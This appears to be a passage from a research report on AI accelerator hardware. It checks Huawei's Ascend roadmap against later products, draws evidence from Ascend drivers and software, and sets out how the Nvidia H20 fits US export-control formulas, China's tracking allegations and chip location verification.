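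Huawei's product pages do not help identify the supplier. One page for the Atlas 650E lists the memory as HBM. Another, titled *Atlas 800 AI Server* but covering the same server, lists it as "self-developed on-chip memory". The capacity and speed are identical, so both pages probably describe the same memory in different words.

### How far to trust the roadmap

Analysts can now check Huawei's September 2025 roadmap against the products that followed and the September 2026 keynote by Wang Tao, another rotating chairman.

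| | 2025 roadmap | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026, 2 PFLOPS at FP4, 128 GB | On sale in March 2026; 1.56 PFLOPS and 112 GB in the Atlas 350 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Fourth quarter of 2026, 8,192 chips with 144 GB each | In commercial use; listed with up to 1,024 chips, 96 GB each |
| Ascend 960 | One chip, fourth quarter of 2027 | 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, 960PR in the third |
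| Ascend 960 SuperPoD | Fourth quarter of 2027, 15,488 chips, 30 EFLOPS at FP8 | Third and fourth quarters of 2027, 4,096 chips, 8 EFLOPS at FP8 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028, with the 980 to follow in 2029 |

Huawei kept to its dates for the 950, but the products it lists fall short of the full specification, most of all in system size. The listed SuperPoD has 1,024 chips, an eighth of the promised 8,192. At 919 TFLOPS per chip, that gives 0.94 EFLOPS, against the 8 EFLOPS that Xu announced. Huawei could still deliver the 8,192-chip version by the end of 2026.

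Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reported that the next chip, the 960, would arrive nine months early. That is true of the 960DT, but the 960PR moved forward by only three months. Accounts also differ on what will happen to the 960DT in early 2027. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, wrote that it would be "ready", which can be months before customers receive a chip in quantity, while 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, wrote that Huawei would formally launch it.

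According to 董 (2026), *华为全联接大会*, the 960 SuperPoD will go on sale in an air-cooled version in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled version in the fourth. The complete system is therefore at most one quarter early, and it has about one-fourth as many chips as in the 2025 plan. Huawei may intend it as an additional model rather than a replacement for the larger one.

The per-chip performance target has hardly changed. Dividing 30 EFLOPS by 15,488 chips gives 1.94 PFLOPS per chip, and dividing 8 EFLOPS by 4,096 chips gives 1.95, both of which round to the 2 PFLOPS that Xu promised. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 288 GB of memory for the Ascend 960, while "up to 1 PB" across 4,096 chips is about 250 GB each. Memory per chip may have shrunk, but rounding could account for the difference.

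Claims about improvements from one chip to the next need the same check. Xu said that the 960 would have twice as many interconnect ports as the 950, but Forrester lists interconnect bandwidth of 2 TB/s for the 950 and 2.2 TB/s for the 960, an increase of only 10 percent. Xu also said that every new chip would have more memory than its predecessor, but Forrester lists 288 GB for both the 960 and the 970.

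Even reports of what Huawei has already deployed can be wrong. 董 reports that more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs are in use, but 杨's fuller account of the speech makes clear that these are 910C systems. A thousand 950 SuperPoDs with 1,024 chips each would contain over a million 950DTs, about three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Roadmap figures are therefore reasonable evidence of the peak Huawei is designing for, but weaker evidence of what a typical customer will get. The listed 950 products have 80 to 92 percent of the headline FP8 performance. If the 960 follows the same pattern, its products will have about 1.6 to 1.8 PFLOPS, or 0.8 to 0.9 times the H100's performance. One generation is limited evidence for this estimate, and the 960 is harder to make because it has to double performance on what is probably the same SMIC process.

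The roadmap gives no production volumes. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the 2026 event that supply could not keep up with demand. Launching a chip earlier does not relieve that shortage unless Huawei can also obtain more dies and memory.

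## Ascend drivers and firmware: what software releases and live chips disclose

Huawei publishes much of the software customers need to run Ascend chips. Because this software has to match the hardware, its release notes, code and manuals contain chip names, core counts and number formats that product announcements often leave out. Anyone with access to a working chip can also read its core count and time its arithmetic. These sources suggest that the 910C comes in several grades, and that well-written programs reach 82 to 88 percent of its matrix units' peak speed.

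### Firmware, driver and CANN

Firmware runs on the chip and its circuit board. It sets the clock speed and slows the chip if it overheats or draws too much power. The driver runs on the host computer, where it loads programs onto the chip, assigns memory and collects readings. CANN, Huawei's programming software, turns an AI model into instructions for the chip's cores. A Huawei diagram shows CANN's libraries, compiler and runtime between the driver and AI frameworks such as PyTorch.

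Each layer depends on different facts about the hardware. Firmware needs the clock and power limits of the individual chip and a record of its active cores, while the driver needs the chip's model and memory size. CANN needs the core count to divide up the work, the sizes of the small memories inside each core, and the number formats the core supports. A program gives the same answer at any clock speed, so CANN needs the clock only to predict how long a calculation takes. Software is therefore better evidence of core counts and formats than of clock speeds.

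Software that doesn't match the hardware quickly causes errors. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write Ascend programs, describes a program developed on a 910B2 that failed 12 of 20 test cases on a 910C. On the 910C, two parts of the program had calculated the layout of the on-chip memory differently.

### Chip names and core counts in the code

Huawei's *图内AI Core和Vector Core全局核数配置* explains that CANN installs configuration files listing each chip version's cores. An analyst can therefore look up a version's core count without having the chip. A program may use fewer cores than the maximum.

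Huawei's open-source file *platform_ascendc.cpp* (2025) lists the chip names that CANN accepts. It has six names for the 910B, six that begin with "910_93", nine for the 950PR and 24 for the 950DT. Huawei's white paper gives only three core counts for the 950 series, so most of the series' 33 names must differ in something else, such as memory, or stand for versions that Huawei has not released. Three of the 33 end in "950x", "950y" and "950z", which look like placeholders.

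The name a running chip reports can show which product a code name refers to. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend programs, ran on 910Cs that report the name "Ascend910_9392", so the "910_93" names belong to the 910C. CANN puts these names in the same family as the 910B, which is consistent with the 910C being a package of two 910B-type dies.

The code also repeats the naming problem in Huawei's older documents. It uses "Ascend910B" as the family name for the 2022 generation, but its list of individual models puts the same string in the original 910 family, as the 910 B of 2019. If one part of the software cannot read the chip's name, it substitutes "Ascend310P", a different product. An analyst with only a log file could mistake that default for a real reading.

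Names can change too. In July 2026, *fix ascend350 soc version position bug*, by the developer li-xingyue-lxy, moved an entry called ASCEND350 that had shared a number with another chip. The name resembles Huawei's Atlas 350 card, but that card's 950PR already has its own entries, so ASCEND350 may be a different chip. The same code treats ASCEND910_95 as another name for ASCEND950. ASCEND910_95 was probably a working name, and a search of older code for "950" could miss it.

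### Checking the 950's arithmetic

Huawei's manuals for programmers can confirm details that its specification sheets leave open. The clock speed of 1.65 GHz inferred for the Ascend 950 rests on the assumption that each matrix unit performs 8,192 operations per cycle at FP16. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, which covers the 950's core design, states that the unit multiplies two 16-by-16 grids of FP16 numbers in one cycle:

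16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-adds = 8,192 operations

This supports the assumption and makes the alternative, a larger matrix unit at half the clock speed, very unlikely.

The manual also says that each vector unit processes 256 bytes per cycle, or 128 FP16 values. With two vector units per core and two operations per multiply-add, that gives 512 operations per cycle. The white paper's performance figures imply 1,024. *CANNBot-CAKE* describes the new vector units as "dual-issue", meaning they can start two instructions at once, which may explain the missing factor of two.

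The manual lists FP8 but not FP4 among the matrix unit's formats. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* do list matrix operations in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which groups of values share a scaling factor, so the manual's omission does not contradict Huawei's FP4 claims.

### What release dates show about shipments

CANN 9.0.0 added a separate package of operations for the 950PR, along with support for the Atlas 350 card. Huawei's *Version Compatibility* gives the minimum software for the main functions of its testing tool on each product:

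| Product | Minimum driver package | Minimum CANN |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 350 card | 25.7.RC1 | 9.0.0 |
| Atlas 850E and 650E servers | 25.6.RC1 | 9.1.0 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 25.1.RC1 | 9.1.0 |

The 650E and the SuperPoD use the 950DT, so support for that chip arrived one CANN version after support for the 950PR. The SuperPoD came after the Atlas 350 but has the lowest minimum driver version, so analysts cannot date a product by its driver number.

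The interval between software and hardware releases varies. CANN's *CHANGELOG* (2026) dates a test version of CANN 9.0.0 with 950PR support to 31 March 2026. Huawei had shipped samples of the chip in January and put the Atlas 350 on sale in March, so some customers had the hardware before this public release.

Public software for the 950DT came well before the chip's planned launch. In March 2026 the developers of CATLASS, Huawei's library of matrix-multiplication code, confirmed that they would support both 950 chips. A test version of CANN 9.1.0 followed on 31 May, according to a later copy of the *CHANGELOG*. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* gives the 950DT's original availability date as the fourth quarter of 2026. An analyst who treated either software date as the shipment date would have been at least four months early by that schedule.

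### What a running chip discloses

The basic tool for inspecting an Ascend chip is the npu-smi command. csu-fangjun's *Basics* includes a 910B example that shows the chip's name, health, power, temperature, core usage and memory. On 910C systems, a more detailed query returns a chip name and a four-digit "NPU Name", which together identify the version, according to Huawei's *GetSocVersion*. skills.sh's *npu-smi* (2026), a command guide that its developers checked on a 910B3 server, warns that the fields can vary with the firmware.

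A second Huawei tool, Ascend DMI, shows the number of AI cores, matrix units and vector units, the total memory, and an identifier for the die, according to Huawei's *Real-Time Device Status*. The core count is the most useful of these readings because it distinguishes chip grades that share a name.

Papers on the 910C give three different core counts:

| Source | AI cores per die | FP16 peak per package, including vector units |
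|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 24 | 752 TFLOPS |
| Xue and colleagues | 25 | About 805 TFLOPS |
| *CANNBot-CAKE* | 20, from 40 vector units | About 627 TFLOPS at 1.8 GHz |

The second row comes from *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of Ascend chips for scientific computing at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. It lists 25 cores and a matrix-unit peak of 378.9 TFLOPS per die, which requires a clock speed of 1.85 GHz. A package with two such dies would peak at about 758 TFLOPS, close to the 800 TFLOPS that many analysts use for the 910C. The analysts' figure may therefore describe a real grade rather than an early plan that Huawei abandoned.

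The differences could also have other explanations. Xue and colleagues label their core counts "nominal", so the counts may come from documents. The device in *CANNBot-CAKE* may have had more cores than its operator made available to the program. Still, if Huawei sells many 910Cs with 40 cores, an estimate that assumes 800 TFLOPS for every unit is too high.

The core count that Huawei's tool reports is also Huawei's own claim, but a user can check it by timing identical tasks that each occupy one core. On a die with 24 cores, 24 tasks launched together should take about as long as one, while a 25th has to wait for a free core and roughly doubles the total time.

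### Measured speed against the stated peak

The best test of peak performance is a large matrix multiplication, which keeps the matrix units busy. Huawei includes such a test in Ascend DMI. By default, the test repeats a multiplication 6 million times, according to Huawei's *Computing Power Test*, and reports the duration, power and speed in TFLOPS.

Published tests use different programs and formats, but their results are close when all are compared with the peak of the matrix units alone:

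| Test | Hardware | Matrix-unit peak (TFLOPS) | Measured (TFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, FP16 multiplication | 910B, 20 cores | 295 | About 259 | 88% |
| Xue and colleagues, FP16 multiplication | 910C, one die, 25 cores | 379 | About 324 | 86% |
| Zuo and colleagues, 8-bit integer multiplication | 910C, one die, 24 cores | 708 | 582 to 622 | 82 to 88% |
| Liao and colleagues, 16-bit attention | 910C, both dies, 48 cores | 707 | 614 | 87% |

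Zuo and colleagues reported that CANN's own multiplication routines reached 77.4 to 82.7 percent of peak. The table converts these figures on the assumption that Zuo and colleagues used the same peak as elsewhere in their paper, a peak that includes the vector units. *AscSpMM* (2026) compares the 910B3's 313 TFLOPS with the 312 TFLOPS of Nvidia's A100 as if both were matrix speeds, but the 910B3's figure also includes the vector units.

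Pengcheng Laboratory's results are the most independent in the table, because Huawei engineers took part in the other two studies. The agreement among the three studies makes it unlikely that Huawei has greatly exaggerated either chip's peak performance, but it is not evidence about the 950. *CANNBot-CAKE* reports scores for 53 operations on the 950PR, but these combine correctness with relative speed and cannot be converted into TFLOPS.

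The evidence on memory bandwidth is weaker. Zuo and colleagues recorded 195 to 327 GB/s during their multiplications, 12 to 20 percent of the 1,600 GB/s stated for one die. Because the program reused data already on the chip and needed to fetch little more, these figures do not show that the memory is slow. Measuring the maximum bandwidth would require a program that moves large amounts of data and does almost no arithmetic.

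### Three reasons for a shortfall

When a chip runs below its peak, the cause may be the hardware, a firmware setting or the software.

**Hardware.** Some calculations cannot reach the peak even with perfect software. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, a Huawei benchmark for AI-written Ascend programs, calculate the shortest possible time for each test on a 910B2. They treat the core as six units that work at the same time, including the matrix unit, the vector units and the channels that move data. The slowest unit determines the total:

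shortest time = min over program designs of (max over units of work ÷ peak rate)

Data movement limited performance in 63 percent of the 1,060 test cases, and vector arithmetic did in 26 percent. The matrix unit, which supplies nearly all of the advertised peak, limited performance in only 11 percent.

Matrix size affects whether memory or the matrix units limit a chip's speed. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices at FP16 takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, which is at most n ÷ 3 operations per byte. A 24-core 910B can perform about 220 matrix operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Matrices smaller than about 660 by 660 therefore leave the matrix units idle part of the time, unless the data is already on the chip. If a chip is slow with small matrices but fast with large ones, memory is the likely cause.

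**Firmware.** A power or clock cap slows every calculation that depends on the cores. Xue and colleagues' results show how hard this can be to detect from speed alone:

910B: 259 trillion ÷ (20 × 8,192) = 1.58 billion cycles per second

910C die: 324 trillion ÷ (25 × 8,192) = 1.58 billion cycles per second

Both chips worked as fast as they would have with every matrix unit constantly busy at 1.58 GHz. They may both have been capped at that clock speed, or they may have run at their full 1.8 and 1.85 GHz and lost 12 to 14 percent of their time to delays.

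A record of the clock speed during the test would distinguish the two. Huawei's profiling software can display changes in the AI cores' frequency on both chips, according to MindStudio's *Profile Data File Reference*. A clock that stays at 1.8 GHz rules out a cap. If the clock falls, power and temperature readings help show why, and Huawei's own diagnostic warns when the chip overheats during the test. Gao and colleagues run a heavy calculation before timing anything, so that the clock settles at the level it can sustain.

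Analysts can test for immature software by keeping the chip, driver and firmware the same and changing only the program or the CANN version. In *CANNBot-CAKE*, AI agents rewrote one operation over 19 rounds on a 910B2 and cut its total running time from 1,452 to 776 microseconds, a speedup of 1.87 times. The final version still took on average 12.6 times as long as the hardware limit.

*Ascend-SpMM* (2026) found a larger gap for matrices that are mostly zeros. On a chip whose memory and peak performance match the 910B4's, new code ran on average 13 to 21 times as fast as the best existing Ascend software for each of 820 matrices. A benchmark that used the older code would have reflected the quality of the software far more than the capability of the chip.

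### How an update can make old chips faster

A CANN update can bring similar gains to chips that customers already own. Huawei reports that version 9.0.0 sped up one step in training models with DeepSeek's sparse attention by 2 to 6 times on 910B and 910C systems, and improved whole-model efficiency by more than 1.5 times. A firmware update could also raise a clock cap, if the chip's power supply and cooling allow it.

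In an estimate of national training capacity, gains from better software count as higher utilisation. Large matrix multiplications already run at about 85 percent of the matrix units' peak, so perfect software could make them only about 18 percent faster. The potential gains can be much larger for attention, data movement and newer model designs.

Benchmarks therefore go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues give the example of a program that is twice as fast as Huawei's version in one quarter but only 1.4 times as fast in the next, because Huawei's version has improved. The CANN version alone is not enough to reproduce a result, since CANN 9.0.0 works with six series of driver packages. *AscendGYM* sets a better standard by listing CANN 9.0.1, driver 25.5.5 and firmware 7.8.0.9.220, along with the date the driver and firmware were in use.

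### Software support without chips

Developers can write and test code for a chip they do not have. CANN 9.0.0 includes sample programs for the 950PR that run on a simulator, and *CANNBot-CAKE* offers a simulator for developers without a 950. A successful test labelled "Ascend950" is therefore evidence of a physical chip only if the developer says it ran on one. The benchmark scores for the 950PR are stronger evidence, because Gao and colleagues designed the benchmark to time programs on real hardware.

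A "not supported" entry is not reliable evidence either. A 2026 correction, *docs* by m0_73979701, changed the entry for one operation on the 950PR and 950DT from "not supported" to "supported" without changing any code.

Renting a chip avoids these problems, but the cloud company decides which chips to rent out, so they may not be typical. It might offer its best ones to attract customers or keep them for its own models. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Unified Images* (2025) lists its processors as "Ascend snt9b", a cloud name that does not reveal the grade, though a customer with enough access could read the core count and run Huawei's speed test. An analyst who rented a 50-core 910C and assumed that all others matched it would overestimate the peak performance of a 40-core version by about 28 percent.

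## Nvidia's H20: a chip designed to a legal limit

Like American analysts studying Ascend chips, Chinese companies and regulators can test how fast an American chip runs but cannot see everything its maker built into it. The best example is Nvidia's H20, a weaker version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Its speed is not in dispute, because Nvidia chose it to fit a formula in US law, but Chinese officials have asked whether the chip could report its location or be shut down from abroad.

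### The legal formulas

The formulas come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which BIS released in October of that year. The main one defines Total Processing Performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-adds a chip can perform each second. Doubling it gives the advertised peak in TFLOPS, so TPP is that peak multiplied by the bits per value. An exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.

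The calculation uses the highest dense figure the manufacturer claims, so it excludes sparse figures and requires no benchmark. If the chip's number formats give different results, the highest applies. The results are usually close, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed.

The other formula measures how much performance the designer gets from each square millimetre of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

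The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, such as those built on fins. Manufacturers generally adopted these at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, so calculating the density requires knowing the process node of every logic die in the package. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), BIS told exporters to count the whole die, including its cache, to add up all the layers if logic dies are stacked, and to leave out high-bandwidth memory.

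For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Controlled if performance density is |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Any value |

Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, fall into the strictest category. For other controlled chips, exporters could notify BIS and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence, although BIS could still require one.

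The strictest limits are just below the A100's figures. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the chip's 16-bit performance as 312 TFLOPS and its die area as 826 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of 6.04.

The density test makes it harder to get around the TPP limit with small, efficient chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,300, for example, needs more than 719 square millimetres of logic to stay below a density of 3.2. That area is close to that of the largest die a manufacturer can make.

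### The H20 against the thresholds

Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* lists the chip at 296 TFLOPS for FP8 and 148 for FP16. Both give the same TPP. Nvidia makes the H20 from the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, so the calculation is:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The chip's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400 and its density is 9 percent below 3.2, so TPP is the tighter constraint. Another 4 TFLOPS at FP8 would have raised its TPP to 2,400, where a density of 1.6 is enough to trigger the controls.

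The H20 also benefits because the rule counts the area of the whole die, including the many cores that are switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 has 41 percent fewer cores than the top H100. If the applicable area were also 41 percent smaller, the performance density would be about 4.9 and the H20 would need a licence. A purpose-built die with the same performance would also need one if it were smaller than 740 square millimetres.

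*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples about three weeks after BIS released the rule, and described the chip as "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia has designed its Chinese chips by cutting what the rule in force measured. For the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 under the 2022 rule, it reduced the speed of the links between chips and kept most of the processing power. The H20 has the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s but far less processing power.

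The same formulas can rank other chips:

| Chip | Peak used (TFLOPS) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 at FP8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| A100 | 312 at FP16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950, 36 cores | 547 at FP16 | 8,752 | At most about 10.9 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 at FP8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 at FP8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

Nvidia's H100 datasheet gives 3,958 TFLOPS at FP8, but this is a sparse figure, so the legal calculation uses half of it. An exporter who used the sparse figure would get a TPP of 31,664. Lenovo Press prints both the sparse and dense figures for the H200.

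TPP can also reveal mistakes in a specification table. Tom's Hardware lists the H100 at 495 TFLOPS for FP16, which would make its TPP at FP16 half its TPP at FP8. The 495 is the chip's dense figure for TF32, another number format, and the correct FP16 figure is about 990. The H20 is therefore about 6.7 times slower than the H100 at both precisions, whereas the article says it is 3.3 times slower at FP16.

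The top Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,752 at FP16, 8,272 at FP8 and 8,028 at FP4. The results differ because Huawei's figures include the vector units. The highest value counts, so the chip has 55 percent of the H100's TPP and 3.7 times the H20's. If Nvidia had designed the 950, it would have needed a licence to sell it to China.

The 950's density is less certain because its package contains two input-output dies whose process is not public, alongside two compute dies that cover about 800 square millimetres. The density is 10.9 if the input-output dies use planar transistors, but would fall to 7.3 if they don't and they add, for example, 400 square millimetres.

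Published comparisons with "the legal limit" do not always use the same limit. McGuire says the H200 has nine times more processing power than the thresholds allow, and the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives almost ten times. Both figures fit a limit of 1,600, which the H20 exceeds. The H20 was designed to stay below 2,400, and the H200 has 6.6 times that much.

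### Strong at inference, weak at training

TPP does not include memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. It also has more memory, at 96 GB against 80. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) compares the chips by dividing FP8 peak by bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte:

H20: 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte

H100: 1,979 ÷ 3.35 = 590 operations per byte

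On work that needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is faster because it has more bandwidth. Above 590 operations per byte, the cores limit both chips, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

Decode for a single user needs only about two operations per byte. With a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the H20 can produce 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. This 19 percent lead is close to the 20 percent that Patel and colleagues reported for inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also reports a 20 percent lead in peak tokens per second, and 25 percent lower latency when a chip serves few users. The H20's higher bandwidth alone would reduce latency by only about 16 percent.

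The H20's advantage disappears if enough users share each read of the model. On this simple calculation, the H20's cores reach their limit at 37 users and about 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can reach 14,000 tokens a second with more. In practice the crossover takes more users, because the chip must also reread each user's conversation, which adds memory traffic. *Think Before You Grid-Search* concludes that decode at realistic loads stays within the range that favours the H20, while prefill is far outside it.

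Training is usually limited by arithmetic speed, and matching one H100 takes 6.7 H20s. Tom's Hardware reports that an H20 costs $12,000 to $14,000, so 6.7 of them would cost about $80,000 to $94,000, roughly three times the $25,000 to $30,000 price of an H100. They would also draw nearly four times the power. A Chinese developer could still train on H20s despite the higher cost, especially since Nvidia left the links between chips at full speed.

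An estimate of national capacity therefore depends heavily on whether it measures arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Chinese companies had ordered around 700,000 H20s by August 2025, according to reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia delivered them all, they would equal about 105,000 H100s in arithmetic and 836,000 in memory bandwidth. Huawei's claim that its Atlas 350 card has 2.8 times the H20's performance covers only arithmetic.

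### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

*Ban the H20* called the chip a significant gap in the controls. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* asked BIS to block it and extend the rules to inference chips, arguing that inference had become central to training and improving models. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that halted sales. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or combination of the two, which the 2023 formula had left out. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

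The administration reversed course that summer after a trade agreement with China, saying it would license the H20. It then arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. By December, according to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20.

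JD Supra reports that the administration asked for a 25 percent fee when it agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so selling it to China adds much more to the country's training capacity than to its decode capacity. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without H200 exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted exports would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

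The January 2026 BIS rule limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The bandwidth figure includes all working memory attached to the chip, inside or outside the package, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by choosing a different type of memory.

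BIS also made it harder to repeat the H20 strategy. The new policy applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not use it to export a new chip designed to fall just under the higher limits, such as one with a TPP of 20,999. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and exports of a product to China cannot exceed half the amount shipped to US customers.

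In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on enforcing the licence requirements for companies headquartered in China and other listed countries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) explains that the guidance applies to chips in the strictest category and products that contain them. The H100 and H200 are in that category, but the H20 is not.

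### Limits in silicon, fuses and firmware

A maker can limit a chip in the silicon by leaving circuits out of the design. It can also build the full circuit and disable part of it at the factory by blowing fuses, tiny elements on the die that can be changed only once. A firmware limit leaves the circuits working but restricts how the chip uses them, so a later update could change the limit.

The H20's specifications narrow down the possibilities. Nvidia uses the H100's die, and Tom's Hardware suggests that it can turn defective H100 dies into H20s. The circuits that the H20 lacks are therefore probably present but inactive. Switching off 41 percent of the cores would leave 59 percent of the H100's performance, but the actual shares vary widely:

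| Type of arithmetic | H20 (TFLOPS) | H100 (TFLOPS) | Share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 44 | 67 | 66% |
| FP8, matrix units | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| FP64 | 1 | 34 | 3% |

Each remaining core does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at least as fast as an H100 core, but matrix arithmetic at only about a quarter of the speed, so Nvidia must have restricted the matrix units separately. This fits Wccftech's report of a 28 percent loss in a single synthetic benchmark, since the restriction would barely affect a test that makes little use of the matrix units.

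None of these numbers shows whether fuses or firmware limit the matrix units. A benchmark gives the same result either way, and so does a software tool that reports the active cores, because firmware often reads the fuses when the chip starts and supplies the count to the tool. Photographs of the die show which circuits exist but not which ones work. If performance changes after an update, software was at least part of the limit, but if it does not change, the cause could still be fuses or firmware. In 2021, for example, Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, then accidentally removed the limit with one of its own drivers.

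The difference matters for export controls because the laboratory tests that BIS requires measure the chip as it leaves the United States, and might not show whether a later firmware update could raise its performance. A limit set by fuses is much safer for the regulator, but only Nvidia can readily document which kind of limit a chip has.

### China's allegation of hidden functions

In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described the technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents. According to Tom's Hardware, it also ordered large companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to pause H20 purchases while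 it investigated.

China's regulator published no code, network records or chip analysis to show that the H20 can be shut down remotely. China's case rests on motive and technical feasibility. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks two months earlier. The analyst Jon Peddie told Tom's Hardware that processors had long been able to send operating data through their drivers, and that this connection presumably worked in both directions. So the suspicion that someone could send a shutdown command was not absurd.

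Nvidia denied the allegation, saying that its chips have no "backdoors" that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". It argued that a built-in shutdown function would help hackers. Peddie argued that nobody would buy an American chip if the supplier or the government might turn it off. This gives Nvidia a strong commercial reason not to install such a function, but the US government could have different priorities. Nvidia has defended itself publicly with statements, but has not released the complete firmware and hardware design that an independent check would require.

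China could prove its allegation with one recorded transmission of a chip's location or one working shutdown command. Nvidia's denial is harder to prove, because the company would have to show that no such function exists anywhere in the silicon, firmware or driver, and that the chips in China match what it disclosed. Chinese operators can monitor a server's outgoing traffic, which would expose ordinary tracking, or disconnect the server from the internet, which would block it. But monitoring could miss a function that stayed dormant until it received a particular command. No published evidence shows that the H20 has a tracking or shutdown function, but outsiders cannot rule one out.

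Peddie also said that governments can find large data centres without relying on the chips, because infrared sensors in space can detect the heat the centres give off. This shows where a data centre is, but not whether its chips were smuggled.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has since developed software that checks a chip's location, which shows that such a check need not require a new chip design. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates location from the time messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. It also reported that customers could choose whether to install the software and that Nvidia would offer it first for its newer Blackwell chips, so the software is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

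The method relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 100 kilometres per millisecond

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds over fibre. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since a congested network can also delay a message from a nearby chip. The check must also confirm which chip replied, for example with a secret key stored inside it, because a smuggler could otherwise have another machine reply. The check does not require the chip to accept a shutdown command.

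The US Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Its supporters introduced it in May 2025 and said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could "of course" track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

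The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, so it would not necessarily put tracking in every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The options include periodic inspections, company attestations and the timed signals described above. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner could move smuggled chips before a scheduled one. The quoted provisions concern whether a chip has been diverted and do not mention remote shutdown.

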